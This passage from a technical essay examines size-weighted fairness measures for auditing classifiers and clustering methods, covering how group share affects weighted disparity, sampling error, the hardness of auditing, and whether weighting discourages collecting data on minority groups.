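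The same symmetry is familiar in data mining, where the measure is called leverage. *A Tutorial on Statistically Sound Pattern Discovery* (2017) gives an example of 100 apples, of which 40 are big and red. All 40 are sweet, compared with 15 of the other 60. The overall rate of sweetness is 0.55, so the leverage is 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 for the big red apples and 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 for the rest. The tutorial recommends leverage for testing whether two attributes are related overall, but warns that it may miss strong relationships that involve one particular value. An auditor checking whether one small group is mistreated is looking for a relationship of that kind.

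With more than two groups, a change in one group's share also changes the results for the others. Suppose D makes up 10 percent of the lender's new city instead of 1 percent, while A, B and C keep the same proportions among themselves. The accuracy within each group is unchanged, but the overall accuracy falls from 0.876 to 0.851.

| Group | Accuracy | Share, first city | Weighted disparity, first city | Share, second city | Weighted disparity, second city |
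|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.0144 | 0.545 | 0.0268 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.300 | 0.0048 | 0.273 | 0.0025 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.090 | 0.0068 | 0.082 | 0.0042 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.0028 | 0.100 | 0.0251 |

In the second city, D now fails at a threshold of 0.01, as expected. But A's weighted disparity has nearly doubled even though its share has shrunk, and B has gone from slightly below average to slightly above it. C's weighted disparity has dropped by more than a third, mostly because the average has moved closer to C's accuracy of 0.80, although C's members are no better off than in the first city.

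### Groups too small to breach the threshold

No gap can be larger than 1, so a group's weighted disparity can't be larger than its share. A group whose share is at or below γ therefore always passes, whatever decisions the classifier makes about its members. In the running example, D's share equals γ. If the classifier made the wrong decision about all 100 members of D, the overall accuracy and D's gap would both be 0.870. D's weighted disparity would be 0.0087, still within the threshold of 0.01.

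This is the smallest possible cut-off, and it is higher when the difference is smaller. A group fails only if α(1 − α) is greater than γ/d. D's actual accuracy is 0.60, compared with 0.879 for everyone else, so D would fail only if it made up at least 3.7 percent of the population. By symmetry, D would pass again above 96.3 percent, because the better-served remainder would then be too small for D to fail.

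For false positives, only members with negative labels count toward a group's share. For D this smaller share is 0.004, so D could not breach any false positive threshold of 0.004 or more. An auditor who wants a threshold to protect a particular group should compare that threshold with the smaller share, because a threshold below the group's population share may still be too high for the group to breach.

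The cut-off matters most when an auditor divides the population finely. *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* gives an extreme example with 256 people and eight yes-or-no attributes, in which every combination of attributes describes exactly one person. A program puts everyone who lacks the first attribute in one cluster and everyone who has it in the other. This is complete segregation by one attribute, and the paper's size-weighted gap for the people who lack that attribute is 1/2. But the gap for each of the 256 combinations is only 1/256. (With two clusters, this gap is twice the weighted disparity.)

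An auditor who listed only the full combinations would find almost no unfairness here. This is the reverse of fairness gerrymandering, in which an auditor misses a problem by looking only at single attributes. Under the plain condition, if several non-overlapping groups each have a gap of at most t, the group that combines them also has a gap of at most t, because its rate is an average of theirs. Weighted disparities, however, can add up when groups are combined, so if 128 groups each pass at γ, the combined group's weighted disparity is guaranteed only to be at most 128γ. Weighted audits therefore need to include the larger groups, as Kearns and colleagues do when they list single attributes as well as combinations.

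### How the comparator changes the result

The formula α(1 − α)d applies when a group is compared with the whole population. Ferrara and colleagues write the weighted rule to compare the group with everyone else, which removes the factor 1 − α and leaves αd. The last column of the table for the case from Foulds and colleagues shows the effect. The two versions are nearly equal at a share of 1 percent, at 0.0069 and 0.007, but αd is twice as large at 50 percent and ten times as large at 90 percent.

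With this comparator, the measure keeps rising as the group grows and can approach 1 instead of stopping at 0.25. A threshold chosen for one version is therefore too strict or too lenient for the other if the list contains large groups. But the change does not help small groups. A group with a share below γ can never fail under either version, since d also cannot exceed 1.

Without a weight, comparing a group with everyone else gives d, which does not depend on the group's share if there are only two groups. Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, define six standard measures as the rate in a protected group minus the rate in the unprotected group. Group size still limits the values this difference can take. In the most uneven of the datasets they simulate, the protected group has 2 of the 56 members, so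 its accuracy can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If neither of the two has a negative label, the group has no false positive rate, and the difference in false positive rates is undefined. With more than two groups, "everyone else" is a mixture of groups, so d changes when the mixture changes.

Comparing every pair of groups avoids this dependence, because each comparison uses only the two groups' rates. Differential fairness, a measure proposed by Foulds and colleagues, is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' rates of the same decision, positive or negative. In their example the largest ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8, so the measure is about 2.08 whether the minority makes up 1 percent of the population or 50 percent.

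An auditor who has only the weighted disparities must divide them by the groups' shares to recover differences between pairs of groups. Shkabrii and colleagues prove that two groups' rates can differ by no more than the sum of their gaps from the average, where each gap is the group's weighted disparity divided by its share. For A and D, the sum is 0.0144/0.60 + 0.00276/0.01 = 0.024 + 0.276 = 0.30. This is the actual difference between their accuracies, because the two groups are on opposite sides of the average.

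Shkabrii and colleagues then derive a limit for when only the sum of the squared weighted disparities across all groups is known. The largest difference between any two groups is at most a constant times the square root of this sum, and the constant depends mainly on the smallest shares. In the running example, the square root is 0.0169 and the constant is about 90, so the limit is 1.52. This limit gives no information, because two accuracies can never differ by more than 1. The constant is smaller when no group is very small. In the criminal justice data they use, the smallest of four groups has 5 percent of the records and the constant is about 20. A small total weighted disparity is therefore good evidence that sizeable groups get similar treatment, but poor evidence about a group like D.

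### Training on the covariance

The identity is useful in training because a covariance is easier to work with than a difference between rates. In the clustering paper, Lee and co-authors use it to train COVA-FC, a program that starts from K-means. K-means is a standard method that places K central points among the data and assigns each person to a nearby one, keeping the average squared distance small. COVA-FC adds a penalty if some group is spread across the clusters differently from the whole population.

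The obvious penalty is the size-weighted gap, which for each group is

share × the sum, over all clusters, of |fraction of everyone in the cluster − fraction of the group in the cluster|.

The measure is the largest value for any group. It is simple to calculate but awkward to minimize. Moving one person to another cluster changes the fractions for everyone, so a program cannot easily update many people's assignments at once.

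Lee and co-authors prove that this gap equals a covariance. For each cluster, the share times the difference between the fractions is, apart from its sign, the covariance between being in the group and being in the cluster. They replace the absolute values by giving each cluster a score of 1 or −1, chosen to make its term positive. The gap is then the covariance between group membership and the score of a person's cluster, which can be written as an average with one term per person. Once the program has fixed the scores and found the group with the largest gap, it can update everyone's assignments in parallel.

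The identity was not enough to make training work. When each person had to belong wholly to one cluster, small changes could abruptly change which group had the largest gap, and training often failed. COVA-FC therefore allows partial membership in several clusters during training, and may spread the penalty over several groups. On the Adult census data, a version that kept whole assignments ended with a gap of 0.1046, compared with 0.0002 for a version that allowed partial membership. Both gaps were measured after assigning each person to the cluster in which they had the largest membership.

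For n people with d numerical features, K clusters and q yes-or-no attributes, the number of steps in each round of COVA-FC is roughly proportional to n(Kd + K + 2^q). For the closest competing method, variational fair clustering (VFC), it is roughly proportional to nK(d + 2^q), so each additional group adds K times as many steps. Several other methods solve large optimization problems, and their running time grows as the cube of the number of people. On Dutch census data with 60,420 records, COVA-FC took 30 seconds, VFC took 48, and four other methods took between 64 and 292. On 1.66 million American records, COVA-FC took 180 seconds and VFC took 579, with similar gaps of 0.19 and 0.18.

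COVA-FC also reached lower gaps than VFC on all five datasets where Lee and co-authors compared the lowest that each could achieve.

| Dataset | Lowest gap, VFC | Lowest gap, COVA-FC | Clustering cost, VFC | Clustering cost, COVA-FC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.0158 | 0.0002 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Dutch | 0.0146 | 0.0026 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Civilcomments | 0.0063 | 0.0009 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Bank | 0.0354 | 0.0000 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
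| Communities | 0.0171 | 0.0056 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

A lower average squared distance means tighter clusters. The fairer result increased this distance only slightly on four datasets, but by almost half on Communities, which has 18 attributes.

VFC has trouble with that dataset because its formula divides by the number of a group's members in each cluster, which can be close to zero. As Lee and co-authors raised VFC's fairness penalty, the gap fell at first, but then the calculation broke down and the program returned the ordinary K-means result. COVA-FC does not divide by this number, so very small groups do not destabilize it.

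Small groups have almost no influence on the size-weighted gap. Communities has 1,994 records in 1,180 groups, fewer than two per group on average. The differences for a group can add up to at most 2, so a group of one has a size-weighted gap of at most 2/1,994, or about 0.001. Even a group of five cannot exceed about 0.005, which is below the lowest gap that COVA-FC reached. A final gap of 0.0056 is therefore compatible with any assignment for groups of five or fewer.

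Lee and co-authors address the opposite problem, that larger groups can also escape the penalty if the list contains only full combinations. They added groups defined by one or two attributes to the list for Communities. This substantially reduced the gaps for those larger groups but slightly increased the gap for the full combinations.

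## The statistical case for weighting by size

Kearns and colleagues added the weight because a small group's rate in a sample may be far from its true rate. We can see how much this justifies the weight by treating the 10,000 people in the running example as a random sample from a much larger population.

### Groups that no imperfect classifier can pass

In the running example, the classifier misclassifies 1,240 people. Its accuracy on that group is 0, so the group's gap is 0.876, equal to the overall accuracy.

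One-person groups cause a similar problem. The classifier's accuracy on each is either 1 or 0, which differs from the overall accuracy of 0.876 by 0.124 or 0.876. With an unweighted threshold of 0.05, all 10,000 one-person groups therefore fail, including the 8,760 whose member the classifier gets right.

Weighting by share solves the problem of one-person groups but not that of the set of misclassified people. A one-person group has a weighted disparity below 0.0001, well under the threshold of 0.01, so it passes. The set of misclassified people has a share of 0.124 and a weighted disparity of 0.124 × 0.876 = 0.109, more than ten times the threshold. The auditor therefore still has to limit the list to groups that people's attributes can describe. Kearns and colleagues compare a complaint on behalf of the misclassified to overfitting, or fitting a model to accidents of the data.

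### The sampling error of each measure

If an auditor draws n people at random, about αn of them belong to G and (1 − α)n do not. Assume that a single outcome has the same standard deviation, σ, inside and outside the group. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, σ = √(p(1 − p)). The average over G's members then has variance σ²/(αn), and the average over everyone else has variance σ²/((1 − α)n).

The gap equals (1 − α) times the difference between these two averages, so its variance is

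(1 − α)² × [σ²/(αn) + σ²/((1 − α)n)] = σ²(1 − α)/(αn).

The square root gives the typical sampling error of the gap, and multiplying by α gives the error of the weighted disparity:

- Plain gap: σ√((1 − α)/(αn))
- Weighted disparity: σ√(α(1 − α)/n)

The error of a group's gap keeps growing as the group's share shrinks toward zero, but the error of its weighted disparity shrinks toward zero too. The weighted error is largest, at σ/(2√n), for a group that makes up half the population. Since σ is at most 0.5, the weighted error for any group in a sample of 10,000 people is at most 0.0025. In the running example, overall accuracy is 0.876, so σ is about 0.33.

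| Group | People in sample | Gap | Error of gap | Weighted disparity | Error of weighted disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | 0.024 | 0.0027 | 0.0144 | 0.0016 |
| D | 100 | 0.276 | 0.033 | 0.0028 | 0.0003 |

The error of D's gap is about twelve times that of A's. After weighting by group size, D's error is about a fifth of A's. An auditor can therefore quote one small margin of error for every group, however tiny, when reporting weighted disparities, but not when reporting unweighted gaps.

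But the weight adds no information about D. It multiplies the gap and the error by the same number, so their ratio stays the same. D's gap is about 8.4 times its sampling error with or without the weight, and A's is about 8.9 times its own. The sample is therefore nearly as good evidence of a difference for D as for A, although D's weighted disparity is only a fifth of A's. (D's own accuracy of 0.60 implies a σ of 0.49. With that value, D's gap is still more than five times its error.)

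### A guarantee for every group on the list

Kearns and colleagues justify the weight in a short remark, saying that γ's allowances for small groups and small differences are both necessary "from a statistical estimation perspective". The rate in a tiny group is too uncertain to check, and no sample can confirm that two rates are exactly equal, even for a large group. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness*, likewise call the weight a "concession" to the difficulty of estimating rates in small groups.

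The remark justifies having two allowances, but it doesn't justify multiplying them together. A rule that ignored groups below 1 percent of the population and limited every other group's gap to 0.05 would make both allowances without multiplying them.

The product does have a useful property, which Kearns and colleagues go on to prove. With high probability, the weighted disparity in a sample is close to the true value for every group on the list at once, and for every classifier that a developer might choose from a given class. Apart from constants, some logarithmic factors and a term for the chance of failure, the error is at most

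√((V(classifiers) + V(groups)) / n).

Statisticians call this kind of guarantee uniform convergence. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the largest number of people whom the rules can split into included and excluded in every possible way. Suppose each rule has the form "everyone older than t". Some cut-offs include a given person and others exclude them. But with two people of different ages, no cut-off includes the younger and excludes the older, so the VC dimension is 1.

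If groups are defined by a cut-off on a weighted sum of d attributes, the VC dimension is d + 1. For a finite list of N groups it is at most log₂ N, so it is at most 11 for the 2,592 groups in Himmelreich and colleagues' European example. If every set of people counts as a group, the VC dimension has no limit and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The proof relies on the weight. For approval rates, the weighted disparity is the difference between Pr[G] × Pr[approved] and Pr[G and approved]. Each of these is a fraction of the whole population, so the auditor estimates it from all n people, however small G is. The plain gap is this difference divided by Pr[G], which magnifies any error when G is small. An auditor who excludes groups below some minimum share can still get a weaker guarantee for the plain gap. With a minimum share of 1 percent, the margin of error may be 100 times as wide.

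Covering many groups takes surprisingly little data. Kearns and colleagues note that for d yes-or-no attributes, which define 2ᵈ groups, the necessary sample grows only in proportion to d. With ten attributes, and so 1,024 groups, about 53,000 people are enough to estimate one fraction of the population for each group to within 0.01, with 95 percent confidence. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average. With twenty attributes, and so more than a million groups, about 88,000 people are enough.

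Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, prove a similar result for their measure, which is the weighted disparity in approval rates on a different scale. They also include groups defined by only some of the attributes. Each attribute can be present, absent or unspecified, so there are at most 3ᵈ groups, and the required sample size still grows in proportion to d. For several standard measures of the distance between two populations, the required sample size grows exponentially in d.

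The auditor learns less about small groups than these figures suggest. With 88,000 people and a million non-overlapping groups, there would be fewer than one person for every ten groups, so the auditor could not know the rates within most of them. The guarantee still holds because a tiny group's weighted disparity is close to zero whatever the classifier does. Group D's weighted disparity can't exceed its population share of 0.01, so the auditor learns nothing about D from a margin of 0.01.

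### Finding the worst group is a prediction problem

Even with enough data, the auditor still has to find the group with the largest weighted disparity. Checking 2,592 groups one at a time is easy, but each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to predicting the classifier's decisions from people's group attributes alone.

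Suppose the classifier approves half of all people, so a blind guess is right half the time. Group G has a share of α and an approval rate of 1/2 + β, so its gap is β. A predictor guesses "approved" for members of G and "rejected" for everyone else. It is right about a fraction 1/2 + β of the members. Departures from the average cancel out across the population, so the approval rate outside G is 1/2 − αβ/(1 − α), and the predictor is right about a fraction 1/2 + αβ/(1 − α) of non-members. Its overall accuracy is

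α(1/2 + β) + (1 − α)(1/2 + αβ/(1 − α)) = 1/2 + 2αβ.

The extra accuracy is twice the weighted disparity. If G's approval rate is below average, the predictor makes the opposite guesses and gains the same amount. In the gerrymandering example, where race and gender together determine every decision, black men and white women have a combined share of 1/2 and a gap of 1/2, so the predictor's accuracy is 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.

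When the approval rate isn't one half, the fair comparison is with a random group of the same size. In the loan example, the classifier approves 71.6 percent of people overall and 40 percent of D. A predictor that guesses the classifier's decisions by answering "rejected" for D and "approved" for everyone else is right 71.80 percent of the time. If a random 1 percent of people replaced D, it would be right 71.17 percent of the time. The difference is 0.0063, again twice D's weighted disparity of 0.0032.

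Hsu and colleagues base a search method on this relationship. They look for the best predictor among groups of one fixed size, then repeat the search at evenly spaced sizes. Searching from 10 to 90 percent of the population in 80 steps, for example, would miss the true maximum by at most 0.02.

This link gives a second, computational reason for the weight. Standard learning programs maximize average accuracy, and the product of share and gap is a gain in average accuracy, so auditors can search for badly treated groups with familiar tools such as logistic regression. These tools are not designed to find the largest plain gap, and a search for it would tend to end at tiny groups.

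The link also means that auditing is at least as hard as the prediction problem. Computer scientists call the problem of finding a good rule when no rule fits the data perfectly "agnostic learning". For some simple kinds of rule, under standard assumptions, no efficient program can always do even slightly better than chance at this problem. Kearns and colleagues conclude that no efficient audit can always succeed for groups defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes, or by a weighted sum of attributes with a cut-off. Weighting by group size stabilizes the estimates without making it easy to find the groups that are treated unfairly.

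The worst cases might be contrived, so Hsu and colleagues studied attributes that follow a bell curve in every direction. Auditing groups that lie on one side of a flat boundary is still hard, even if the auditor only wants to know whether a badly treated group exists. Their proof assumes that "learning with errors", a problem about recovering a secret from noisy equations, is hard. But they found an efficient approximate method for boundaries through the center of the data, which make every group half the population.

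*Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that there too, under the same assumption, no efficient method can shrink its margin of error faster than a certain rate as the number of attributes grows. The two results are compatible because the earlier method works for a fixed margin.

In practice, auditors use methods that usually work but come without guarantees. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for groups defined by 18 attributes, mostly about the racial makeup of communities. If such a search finds nothing, a badly treated group may still exist. Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimization, which can in principle prove that it has found the worst-treated group but may take very long. Hsu and colleagues warn that rounding errors and complicated shortcuts in the software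 for such problems can make it wrongly report that no solution exists.

### Covering every possible group

*Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* considers every set of people, not just describable groups. Khani and co-authors first prove that if all groups count equally, no method can reliably estimate the largest gap, however large the sample.

The proof compares two populations. In the first, every group's average loss is within one half of the overall average. The second adds a tiny fraction of new people, split equally into a group whose loss is always 0 and a group whose loss is always 1. At least one of these groups must differ from the overall average by one half or more. If the new people make up one in a million of the population, a sample of 10,000 has a 99 percent chance of containing none of them. The auditor then sees the same data from both populations and has to give the same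 answer, which must be wrong for one of them. A larger sample doesn't help, because the new people could be even rarer.

A weight that falls to zero as group size falls to zero removes this problem. Each of the two new groups has a share of 0.0000005, and its weighted value is at most that share to the power k. This limit is 0.0000005 at k = 1 and 0.0007 at k = 1/2. At k = 0.1 it is 0.23, so an unseen group could still change the answer a great deal.

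For any k above 0 and up to 1, Khani and co-authors prove that a sample proportional to ε^−(2+2/k) is enough to estimate the largest weighted value to within ε. They combine two limits on the error. For groups with a share of at least α, the sampling error is at most about 1/(α√n). For smaller groups, the weighted value is at most αᵏ. The smaller of the two limits is largest where they are equal, so setting both to ε and solving for n gives the formula. Under this formula, halving the error takes 16 times as many people at k = 1, 64 times as many at k = 1/2 and 1,024 times as many at k = 1/4.

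These sample sizes are sufficient, but the theorem doesn't show that they are necessary. At k = 1 they are larger than necessary, because the largest value over all groups then equals half the average distance between a person's loss and the mean loss. An auditor can estimate this average from a sample whose size is proportional to 1/ε².

The computation is also fast, taking a number of steps proportional to n log n for n people. For a group of any given size, replacing a member with someone who has a higher loss raises the group's average, so the worst group must be the people with the highest losses or those with the lowest. A program only has to sort people by loss and try each cut-off, which gives about 20,000 candidate groups for 10,000 people instead of 2^10,000.

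Covering every set of people is easier than covering only the describable ones, but the result may be less useful. If the loss only records whether a decision is right or wrong, the worst group in the running example is the set of 1,240 mistakes. The measure is then 0.109 at k = 1 and 0.308 at k = 1/2. Both values follow from the overall accuracy alone, so an auditor can't use them to tell whether the mistakes fall on D. The measure is more informative when losses vary by degree. Khani and co-authors designed it for cases where nobody has recorded people's demographic groups, and they relate the version with k = 1/2 to the variance of individual losses.

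They also tested the effect of k by training logistic regression models on four datasets about crime, income, credit and reoffending, each with 1,000 to 48,842 records. The measure differed more between training and test data when k was smaller, consistent with the theorem. The group with the largest value was also smaller at lower values of k.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate sampling error, because a model fits its training records better than new ones. This may affect small groups most. Than (2026) explains in *No-Free-Fairness* that a finite sample contains few of their members, so their behavior is harder to learn even from error-free data.

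### The size exponent sets the ranking

The choice of k also determines which group ranks worst. The table shows αᵏ times the gap for the four groups in the running example.

| Size exponent k | A | B | C | D | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0240 | 0.0160 | 0.0760 | 0.2760 | D |
| 1/2 | 0.0186 | 0.0088 | 0.0228 | 0.0276 | D |
| 1 | 0.0144 | 0.0048 | 0.0068 | 0.0028 | A |

D ranks first until k reaches about 0.59, C ranks first from there to about 0.61, and A ranks first after that. The classifier and the data are the same throughout, so an auditor's finding that A is the worst case depends partly on the choice of exponent.

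The sampling-error formula gives some reason to prefer k = 1/2 to k = 1. Weighting by the square root of the share makes the sampling error σ√((1 − α)/n), which is nearly the same for all small groups. In the running example, it is 0.0021 for A and 0.0033 for D. Weighting by the full share makes D's error only a fifth of A's, so k = 1 discounts small groups more than is needed to equalize precision.

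Cherian and Candès (2023) ran into the same problem in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* when they tried to put a lower limit on every group's gap that would hold for all groups at once. With many groups, the errors of the plain gaps are too unstable for the bootstrap, which estimates sampling error by resampling the data. They first stabilized the errors by multiplying each one by roughly the square of the group's share, but they then had to divide by the square of the share to convert back to gaps. D's margin of error would be 3,600 times as wide as A's, and in their own test the limits were useless for all but the largest groups.

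They then rescaled the errors so that, for groups above a minimum share (1 percent in the test), the effective weight was the square root of the share. D's margin would now be about 8 times as wide as A's. The new limits were usable for a much wider range of group sizes, though slightly looser for the largest groups. An audit of very many groups therefore needs some discount or minimum size for small groups, but the discount doesn't have to be the share.

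### Short lists of named groups

The argument for weighting is much weaker if the auditor names a few groups in advance. If the list contains only A, B, C and D, neither the set of mistakes nor any single person counts as a group. The impossibility proof doesn't apply, because it relies on a group so rare that the sample misses it. Each of the four measured gaps gets closer to its true value as the sample grows, even without weighting.

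The auditor still needs enough people from each group. About 370 members of D would be enough to estimate accuracy for that group to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. With fewer members, the auditor can report the gap with a wide margin of error. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to choose sample sizes so that an audit is likely to detect unfairness, including when groups differ in size.

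Sometimes the margin is too wide to support any conclusion. Ferrara and colleagues point out that a group with only a few people in the sample may never provide conclusive evidence of bias, however large its gap, and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* warns that a model trained to close such gaps may end up fitting noise. But this uncertainty depends on the number of group members in the sample, while the weight depends on the group's share. D would have about 100 members in a sample of 10,000 and about 10,000 in a sample of a million, but its weight would be 0.01 in both.

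## Adding data: more of one group or more of everyone

D stays at 1 percent when the sample grows from 10,000 to a million because every group grows in proportion. A developer worried about D would probably look for more members of D, which would raise both its numbers and its share of the data. These two ways of adding data can change the weighted disparity in opposite directions.

### Three effects of new records

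New records can change a group's share of the dataset, and they can change the classifier if the developer retrains it on them. They also make the auditor's estimates less noisy.

Suppose a developer wants records on 1,100 members of D instead of 100. One way is to recruit 1,000 more members of D, which gives a dataset of 11,000 people, 10 percent of whom belong to D. The other is to recruit 100,000 more people at random, about 1,000 of whom will belong to D. The dataset then has 110,000 people, and D is still 1 percent of it.

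If the developer does not change the classifier, its accuracy for D remains 0.60. Recruiting only members of D still raises D's weighted disparity from 0.0028 to 0.0251, as in the lender's second city, while recruiting at random leaves it at 0.0028. Both methods improve the auditor's estimate of D's accuracy equally, reducing its standard error from 0.049 to 0.015.

By contrast, the sampling error of the weighted disparity, σ√(α(1 − α)/n), can rise as the developer adds data. With σ still at 0.33, it falls from 0.0003 to 0.0001 if the developer recruits at random, but rises to 0.0009 if the developer recruits only members of D, which makes D's weighted disparity less precise in absolute terms.

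Noise also raises the average measured gap, because a gap is an absolute value and chance differences in either direction count as positive. If D's true gap were zero, the measured gap would still average about 0.026 in an audit with 100 members of D and about 0.008 in one with 1,100. An auditor could mistake this drop for an improvement in the classifier.

*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) shows how noise can distort a comparison between an old model and its replacement. In its example, the old model has a rate of 0.50 in both groups, while the new model has 0.50 in one and 0.55 in the other, so the true gap grows by 5 percentage points. With 500 people in one group and 2,000 in the other, noise inflates the old model's gap by 1.99 points on average and the new model's by only 0.04, so the audit reports an average increase of about 3 points. Averaging ten such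 audits makes the result vary less, but it still centers on about 3 points.

Ceross and Zhu test both models on the same records, none of which were used to train either model. This keeps the group shares and the sample size fixed, so a true difference between the results comes from the retraining alone. They also report each group's rate, because a gap can shrink when the better-off group does worse.

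### The argument about incentives

Himmelreich and colleagues object that weighting by share discourages developers from collecting data on minorities, because adding records raises the minority's share of the data. A larger share raises the weighted disparity, so a classifier that used to pass the fairness test may now fail it.

In the paper's example, a group's accuracy is 0.15 and overall accuracy is 0.85, a difference of 0.7. With a population share of 0.01, the group's weighted disparity is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. When the share rises to 0.2, the weighted disparity becomes 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, which the 2024 version of the paper incorrectly gives as 0.014.

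The corrected product is still too high, because the overall accuracy can't stay at 0.85 when a fifth of the people have an accuracy of 0.15. At the original share, the accuracy for everyone else is (0.85 − 0.01 × 0.15)/0.99, or about 0.857. With the group at a fifth of the data, the overall accuracy is

0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.857 = 0.716.

The gap is then 0.566 and the weighted disparity is 0.113, about 16 times the original value. Because of an arithmetic error, the printed figure is only double the original.

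A larger problem is that the group's accuracy remains 0.15 even though its share of the records is twenty times as large. Developers usually collect data to retrain the classifier, hoping it will do better. Whether the weighted disparity rises depends on how much the classifier improves.

If D made up 10 percent of the data and everyone else's accuracy stayed at 0.879, D's accuracy would have to rise from 0.60 to about 0.85 just to keep its weighted disparity at 0.0028. To pass at a threshold of 0.01, D would need an accuracy of at least about 0.77. A retrained classifier with an accuracy of 0.75 for D would cut D's error rate from 0.40 to 0.25, but D would fail the test it passed before.

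### A law for group loss

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, studied how a group's loss depends on the makeup of the training data. They propose that, once a group has some minimum number of records,

loss in G ≈ s·n_G^(−p) + t·n^(−q) + u.

Here n_G is the number of training records from G, and n is the total number. The constants s, t and u differ between groups. The first term shrinks as the developer adds records from G, the second shrinks as the developer adds records from any group, and the third does not depend on the amount of data.

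Special cases show what the terms mean. If the developer trains a separate model for each group, records from other groups don't reduce a group's error, so t is zero. If group membership has no bearing on the prediction, and the model reflects this, s is zero. A linear model falls between these cases if two groups share slopes but each has its own baseline. Records from both groups help estimate the slopes, but only members of G help estimate G's baseline. The error from estimating that baseline is proportional to 1/n_G, so p is 1.

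*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) considers groups that share one model. Data from either group can help both, because both rely on the same predictor. But if the groups' features are distributed differently, the same error in the predictor can cause a larger loss for one group than for the other, even when the groups have equal numbers of records.

Rolf and colleagues also used the law to find the training mix that minimizes average loss over the whole population. If s and p are the same for every group, each group's best share of the training data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = 1 this is the square root, and in the running example A gets 45 percent of the data, B 32, C 17 and D 6. D gets almost six times its population share because an extra record lowers loss most for the group with the fewest records. So even a developer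 with no particular interest in fairness may have reason to oversample D. An audit that took its weights from this dataset would then count D's gap nearly six times as heavily as one that used population shares.

### Deriving the effect on the weighted disparity

The following derivation is a simplified calculation based on the law, and Rolf and colleagues do not make it themselves. As before, d is the difference in accuracy between G and everyone else. Suppose that everyone else's accuracy is constant and that d shrinks as G gets more training records:

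d = v·n_G^(−p),

where v is a constant. Since n_G = αn, the weighted disparity is

α(1 − α)d = v(1 − α)·α^(1−p)·n^(−p).

For a small group, 1 − α is close to 1, which leaves approximately v·α^(1−p)·n^(−p).

If the developer adds data from every group in proportion, the group's share α stays constant and the total n grows, so the weighted disparity falls for any p above zero. If the developer instead raises a small group's share while keeping the total constant, the group's weighted disparity rises when p is below 1. For example, when p = 1/2, doubling the share doubles the weight but reduces the difference in accuracy by only 29 percent.

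The table applies this to D with p = 1/2.

| | Original data | 1,000 more members of D | 100,000 more people at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of D | 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| D's share | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| D's accuracy after retraining | 0.60 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Plain gap | 0.276 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| Weighted disparity | 0.0028 | 0.0076 | 0.0008 |

Collecting more data from D alone or from everyone improves D's accuracy equally and cuts its plain gap by about 70 percent. But the weighted disparity nearly triples when the added data comes only from D, and falls by 70 percent when it comes from everyone.

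If a developer keeps recruiting only members of D, the weighted disparity will eventually come back down. With the number of other people held constant, it peaks when the group's share of the data reaches (1 − p)/2, which is 25 percent for p = 1/2. It would return to its original 0.0028 only when the dataset contained about 32,600 members of D, more than three times the number of other people.

The calculation favors the developer by assuming that enough of D's own records would remove the whole difference. In the full law, some of the difference may come from the other two terms. Changing the mix doesn't reduce that part, so its contribution to the weighted disparity grows almost in proportion to the share.

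The penalty disappears in the linear model with separate baselines. The extra squared error in each group is proportional to 1/n_G, so the weighted disparity between two groups is proportional to (1 − 2α)/n, where α is the smaller group's share. If the total n stays constant, the disparity falls slowly as α rises. The incentive argument therefore doesn't hold for every model, and its strength depends on the value of p in practice.

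### Evidence on the exponent

Rolf and colleagues estimated the exponents on five datasets. They trained models on many subsets that varied in size and group mix, and measured each group's loss on separate test data.

| Dataset and task | Groups | Exponent on the group's own records, p | Exponent on all records, q |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4, whether the subject of a photograph moves by air or land | Animals; vehicles | 0.47; 0.54 | Term close to zero for both |
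| ISIC, whether a skin lesion is malignant | Age 55 and over; under 55 | 0.20; 0.13 | Term close to zero; 0.30 |
| Goodreads, book ratings | History; fantasy | 0.07; 0.02 | 0.37; 0.39 |
| Mooc, whether a student earns a certificate | Secondary education or less; more | 0.14; 0.07 | 0.63; 0.61 |
| Adult, whether income exceeds $50,000 | Women; men | 0.02; 0.21 | 0.59; 0.50 |

Every estimate of p is well below 1. For animal photographs, the fitted law gives an error rate of about 19 percent with 500 training images and 7 percent with 5,000, so a tenfold increase in images cuts the error to about a third. If a small group's difference in accuracy shrank at the same rate, a tenfold increase in its share would more than triple its weighted disparity. On the last three datasets, the size of the whole dataset matters more than the size of the group, so adding a record about a member of the group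 helps little more than adding one about anyone else.

These numbers are rough because they describe each group's loss, whereas the derivation needs the difference between groups, and because the five tasks measure loss in three different ways. The estimates are also unstable. Rolf and colleagues fitted the law to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres and used it to choose the mix for a larger training set. The chosen mixes gave the worse-off genre a lower loss than either an equal split or the population's proportions did, without raising the average loss. But when they repeated this with ten pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 reviews ranged from 0.002 percent to 82 percent.

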